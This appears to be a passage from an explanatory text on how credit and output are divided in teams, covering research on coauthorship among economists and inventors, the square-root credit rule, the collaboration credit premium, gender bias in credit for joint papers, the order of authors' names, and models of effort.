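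Pair terms mattered much more in a computer simulation in which 36 programs had learned, in groups of three, to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Yan and colleagues ran all 7,140 possible trios and compared the predictions with the results. The average squared error was 0.79 with individual terms alone and 0.07 with pair terms, largely because programs that had trained together worked well together. Using the pair terms to choose new partners for a program also gave more than 95 per cent of the best possible score. Dividing the credit requires a unique set of terms, though, because different sets can give the same predictions for other trios but divide the credit differently.

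### Complementarity among economists and inventors

Bonhomme applied his methods to 6,509 economists who each published at least five articles between 1995 and 1999. He measured an article's output by the quality of its journal. Assuming that authors' contributions add up, he found that a paper by two authors was 34 per cent better than the average of what they would have written alone, and a paper by three was 44 per cent better. Differences between authors explained a third of the variation in quality among single-author papers but only 14 per cent among three-author papers. Without a correction for luck, that 14 per cent would have been almost twice as high.

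To look for complementarity, he sorted authors into four types and estimated the average quality of their papers, alone and in pairs:

| Author's type | Alone | With type 1 | With type 2 | With type 3 | With type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 2.44 | 11.27 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.44 | 1.61 | 3.81 | 10.12 |
| 4 | 14.94 | 11.27 | 4.07 | 10.12 | 23.34 |

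Two authors of type 4 and two of type 2 would produce two papers with a total quality of 23.9 if they worked with their own type, but only 8.1 in mixed pairs. For types 4 and 1, the totals are 23.9 and 22.5, so these types are barely complementary. Authors of types 1 and 2 do about equally well alone, but with a top (type 4) coauthor, type 1 does almost three times as well as type 2. A record of solo work can therefore be a poor guide to how good a partner someone is.

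The evidence for complementarity depends on the scale, as with any quality rating. If we take logarithms of the averages in the table, the cross-differences between types 2 and 4 and between types 3 and 4 become slightly negative. But if ten points of quality are worth the same to readers or employers anywhere on the scale, top economists are complements.

Bonhomme's estimates also assume that people do not choose teams based on what they know about the project. If strong researchers tend to join projects with promising ideas, the method credits them with the quality of those ideas. When he also modelled who works with whom, the best way to form pairs changed. The main estimates imply that top authors should work only with one another, while the alternative implies that some should work with authors of type 1, although such pairs hardly ever occurred in the data. Complementarity between strong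 authors appeared in both versions, but the advice about whom to match is much less secure.

He found complementarity among strong inventors too, using citations to patents in computing and communications. In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), Ahmadpoor and Jones studied the same question across all fields of science and patenting. They found that a team's citations depend more on its less cited members than on its more cited ones, and typically lie near the harmonic average of the members' individual levels. For two authors with levels of 40 and 10 citations, the harmonic average is 16 and the ordinary average is 25. The harmonic average corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one half.

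Evidence from ordinary firms is similar. In *Production and Learning in Teams*, Herkenhoff, Lise and colleagues (2024) estimated how American workers' output depends on their colleagues' knowledge and found a supermodular function. They also found that people learn from more knowledgeable colleagues and are not held back by less knowledgeable ones, and that skilled workers group together more than is efficient. A firm that judged a team only by its current output would miss what its members learn.

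### Scoring people and their partners together

*Teamwork and Individual Productivity* (Flores-Szwagrzak and Treibich, 2020) presents a method for scoring individuals without estimating an output function. Each person's score is the sum of their credit from all their projects, and team members divide the credit for each project in proportion to their scores. Scores and credit therefore depend on each other, but if everyone has produced something alone, exactly one set of scores fits. A computer can usually find it by starting with equal scores and recalculating until they stop changing.

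In an example based on theirs, Kim and Max have each produced work worth 18 alone, and Lee has produced work worth 5 alone. Kim and Lee have joint projects worth 50, and all three have a joint project worth 45.

| | Solo work | Score with equal division | Score with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 18 | 58 | 85.4 |
| Lee | 5 | 45 | 23.7 |
| Max | 18 | 33 | 26.9 |

Kim and Lee have the same joint projects and differ only in their solo work, so they divide all their joint credit in the ratio 18 to 5. If Lee produced one more solo project worth 13, the two would have equal records, and Lee's score would rise from 23.7 to 61.6. Such a large change is hard to defend if Kim and Lee are complements, because their solo work may have little to do with what each contributes to their joint work.

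Flores-Szwagrzak and Treibich prove that their rule for dividing credit is the only one that satisfies three conditions. One condition is that nobody else's credit changes when two people with the same joint projects merge into one. The Shapley value doesn't satisfy this condition, since someone could increase their share by splitting an essential task between two companies.

A test of one version of the method used 73,732 economics articles by 29,226 authors and measured output by citations. This version divides a fixed part of the credit equally and the rest according to scores, and it adjusts for career length. Only about one author in six gained compared with equal division. One who had almost no citations for solo work rose from 89th to 41st place because she had succeeded with 66 different coauthors. Another fell from 59th to 97th, although more than half of her citations were for solo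 work, because she had written some of her most cited papers with a Nobel laureate.

An NBA example shows the limits of the approach. The Boston Celtics won the 2008 championship with the established stars Kevin Garnett, Paul Pierce and Ray Allen, and the young Rajon Rondo. In a ranking based on wins and playing time, Garnett was 34th and Rondo 36th. With the new method, Garnett rose to 14th and Rondo fell to 206th. The other three had all won games elsewhere, while Rondo had won only with them. The method gives a low score when such evidence is missing, although its absence only makes Rondo's contribution less certain and doesn't prove that he contributed less.

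### The square-root rule

In research, nobody announces each author's share of the credit. Readers, hiring committees and prize juries form their own views, and the shares they assign need not add up to one. Michaël Bikard, Fiona Murray and Joshua Gans tried to infer the shares from the behaviour of 661 scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over three decades. Gans and Murray (2016) describe the study in *Scientific Teamwork*.

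Suppose each of n authors receives 1/n of the credit for a paper's citations. The scientists would then, on average, have lost credit by working in teams of more than three, because large teams took time away from their other projects. But they often joined such teams. Bikard, Murray and Gans therefore looked for a rule of the form (1/n)ᵇ that would make these choices sensible, and the best fit was b = ½. The scientists behaved as if each author received one over the square root of n:

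| Authors | Equal share | Square-root share | Total credit under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 9 | 11% | 33% | 3 |

Four authors together thus receive twice the credit that one author would get for the same paper.

The study did not observe anyone giving credit. It assumes that the scientists wanted as much credit for citations as possible and understood what they would give up by joining each team. People who enjoy company, want to learn a technique or underestimate how long meetings take would join the same teams even if credit were divided equally. The square root measures how attractive joint work was to these scientists, and credit is only one possible reason they found it attractive.

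### The collaboration credit premium

Shares might add up to more than one because each coauthor has a different employer or manager, who judges only that person, so nobody checks the total. Vakili, Teodoridis and Bikard (2021), in *Detrimental Collaborations in Creative Work*, call the excess a collaboration credit premium. They cite Kay, Proudfoot and Larrick (2018), who found that observers overestimate the creative skills of individuals in firms when they can't see the person's teammates and the contributions are hard to assess.

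Vakili and colleagues used the MIT method on 1,164 economists who did not yet have permanent posts. They estimated that each author of a two-author paper received 79 per cent of the credit, with a plausible range from 68 to 93 per cent. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, which seems to benefit those named early. The estimate was 82 per cent for surnames from A to M and 68 per cent for those from N to Z.

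Vakili and colleagues used this gap to test whether the premium leads to worse research. Surnames are unrelated to talent, but economists whose names come late in the alphabet write fewer joint papers, apparently because they get less credit for them. Comparing economists with different surnames therefore let the researchers estimate the effect of collaborations that credit encourages. Switching from a solo paper to a joint one because of the credit reduced an economist's citations that year by 47 per cent. In a simple comparison, joint papers were associated with more citations, but that may be because good projects attract collaborators.

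The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 2 to 78 per cent. It also assumes that surnames affect citations only through collaboration. Readers may notice and remember first authors more, but that should favour names early in the alphabet and so make joint papers look better than they are. A more serious problem is that Vakili and colleagues compare economists who published the same number of papers in a year, and surnames may also affect how many papers people publish. The study is good evidence that some collaborations exist for the sake of credit, but it does not establish how much they reduce citations. Its findings apply only to those collaborations, not to joint research in general.

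### Women's credit for joint papers

*Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani, Reuben and Schram, 2021) found that women receive less credit than men for joint work. Among economists, men were about as likely to get tenure, a permanent university post, whether they wrote their papers alone or with others. Women were less likely to get tenure the more of their papers were joint, even when the papers were of similar quality.

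Tenure data cannot rule out that the women in the sample contributed less to their joint papers. Sarsons and colleagues therefore also ran two experiments that avoided this problem, and again found bias in how people assigned credit. Evaluators know who did the work on a solo paper, but on a joint paper they have to guess how much each author contributed, and their beliefs about men and women can affect the guess. Dividing credit equally would remove this opportunity for bias, but it would also ignore real differences in contribution.

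### What the order of names can signal

Authors can use the order of their names to tell observers more about who did what. In biology, the first and last authors usually get most of the recognition. Alphabetical order in economics is supposed to show nothing about contributions, but some pairs don't use it when one author has done more, and that affects how people interpret alphabetical lists.

Suppose that in half of all pairs, a main author does 70 per cent of the work and is listed first. In the other half, the authors contribute equally and are listed alphabetically. Adams and Zhou are an equal pair, so Adams is listed first. Papers in alphabetical order include all the equal pairs and half of the unequal ones, so a third of them have a main author in first place. A careful reader will credit Adams with ⅓ × 70 + ⅔ × 50, or about 57 per cent, and Zhou with about 43 per cent, though they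 contributed equally.

*Certified Random* (Ray and Robson, 2018) proposed that equal coauthors toss a coin for the order of their names and print a special symbol between them. Readers then know that the order is random, and each author gets half the credit. Flores-Szwagrzak and Treibich explain that authors who did not contribute equally would list their names by contribution. *Credit Attribution and Collaborative Work* (Ozerturk and Yildirim, 2019) reports that Ray and Robson show their practice would spread even in a field where everyone uses alphabetical order. An earlier model by Engers and colleagues (1999) showed why alphabetical order might persist: departing from it hurts the author with the earlier name more than it helps the other. The American Economic Association now permits certified random order. Name order can convey much less about a team of ten, where the contributions of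 the seventh and eighth authors may differ in many ways.

Senior scientists can also signal who contributed by choosing whom to list as coauthors. Gans and Murray analyse a laboratory head who decides only at the end of a project whether to list a junior scientist. If the head lists juniors only for substantial contributions, readers can trust the list, and juniors have a strong reason to contribute. The arrangement depends on the head keeping a promise to list those who earn it, because a junior without a permanent post can do little about being left off.

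### How expected credit changes effort

How observers divide credit afterward also affects how hard team members work. In Ozerturk and Yildirim's model, the public knows each member's ability but cannot see effort. It gives each member a share of credit equal to the share of the team's effort it expects from them. In equilibrium, these expectations are correct.

A simplified version shows what follows. Let the team's chance of success be X, the sum of the members' efforts. Effort x costs member i xᵏ/(k·aᵢ), where aᵢ is ability and k is greater than 1. Someone who expects a share qᵢ of the credit works until the cost of a little more effort, xᵢᵏ⁻¹/aᵢ, equals qᵢ. Since correct expectations mean that qᵢ = xᵢ/X, we get

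xᵢᵏ⁻² = aᵢ/X.

If k = 3, effort is proportional to ability, so someone who is twice as able as a partner does two thirds of the work and gets two thirds of the credit. If k = 1.5, effort is inversely proportional to the square of ability, and the same person does only a fifth of the work. Ozerturk and Yildirim call the second kind of project "easy", because the cost of extra effort rises slowly. Effort on such a project responds so strongly to credit that if the public gave the abler partner most of the credit, he would do an even larger share of the work than they had credited him with.

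This prediction seems fragile. Suppose the public raises the abler partner's share on the easy project from 20 to 25 per cent. He then does 31 per cent of the work. If the public corrects his share to 31 per cent, he does 44 per cent, and so on until he does everything. A small initial cut in his share eventually leaves him with nothing. If the public learns from experience, people on easy projects seem more likely to end up with all the credit or none than with a division that favours the less able. Gans and Murray describe a similar case in which a project produces a good but not outstanding result and the market gives all the credit to one of its two authors. The other then has no reason to work, which makes the market's judgement correct.

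In Ozerturk and Yildirim (2024), in *Regulating Spillovers in Teamwork*, one person's effort also makes the other's more effective. Each unit of effort by one partner adds β units to the other's contribution, and the public divides credit by these total contributions. Suppose k = 2 and one partner is twice as able as the other. If the two shares have to add up to one, the best share for the abler partner is two thirds. The model gives these shares instead:

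| Spillover β | Abler partner's share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 84% |
| 0.29 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 55% |
| 1 | 50% |

With little spillover, the abler partner gets too much credit and works too hard. With a lot of spillover, the partners' contributions look alike and the abler partner gets too little credit. Ozerturk and Yildirim conclude that an organization may do better by limiting how much its members help each other, even if help is free. They also find that the less able person is less likely to invite a collaborator, for fear of losing the credit. Their conclusion about limiting help depends on the shares of credit adding up to one and on the public being unable to see who helped whom. Better records of who helped whom would often be a less wasteful remedy.

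### When credit adds up to more than one

Credit shares that add up to more than one could reduce free riding without the extra money needed to pay everyone their full marginal contribution. In Ozerturk and Yildirim's 2019 model, every team member should receive more than full credit for a success, because an earlier breakthrough also saves the others from further work.

The square-root rule does surprisingly well in the earlier example where output is k times the product of n people's efforts and effort a costs a²/2. Full effort from everyone is an equilibrium if k times each person's share of the credit is at least 1.

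| Team | Project is worth doing if k is above | Equal shares support full effort from k = | Square-root credit supports full effort from k = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 people | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 people | 4.5 | 9 | 3 |

A team of four can sustain full effort on exactly the projects that are worth doing. Smaller teams still miss some good projects, though fewer than under equal shares. The team of nine can sustain full effort on projects that are not worth doing. If k is 3.5, full effort costs 4.5 in total and produces only 3.5, yet each member receives credit worth 1.17 for effort that costs 0.5.

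Extra credit also affects whether people form a team at all. Suppose two economists can each write a paper worth 100 citations, or use the same time to write one joint paper. The joint paper is better for science only if it is worth more than 200. With half the credit each, the economists will choose it in exactly those cases. With 71 per cent each, they will choose it if it is worth at least 141 citations, and with full credit each, if it is worth more than 100. Gans and Murray found in a similar model that the coauthors' shares of credit should not add up to more than one, because otherwise scientists write together when they should publish separately.

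These two results conflict because they concern different decisions. Giving each member more credit makes people who are already in a team work harder, but it leads people who are deciding whether to join one to choose badly. The conflict is mildest when the work needs everyone, since separate papers are then not an option, and worst when coauthors could easily have worked apart. An evaluator who knows the field can therefore adjust credit to the work, for example by giving more for an experiment that needed both a physicist and a biologist than for a paper that either author could have written alone.

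Promotions and prizes are limited, so generous credit for joint work also puts people who work alone at a disadvantage. INSEAD Knowledge's *Detrimental Collaborations*, which summarizes the study of economists for managers, recommends close attention to projects whose members report to different bosses. If one person judged all the members, their shares of the credit would be more likely to add up to one. That would reduce the reward for pointless collaboration, but it would also bring back the free riding that the extra credit had offset.
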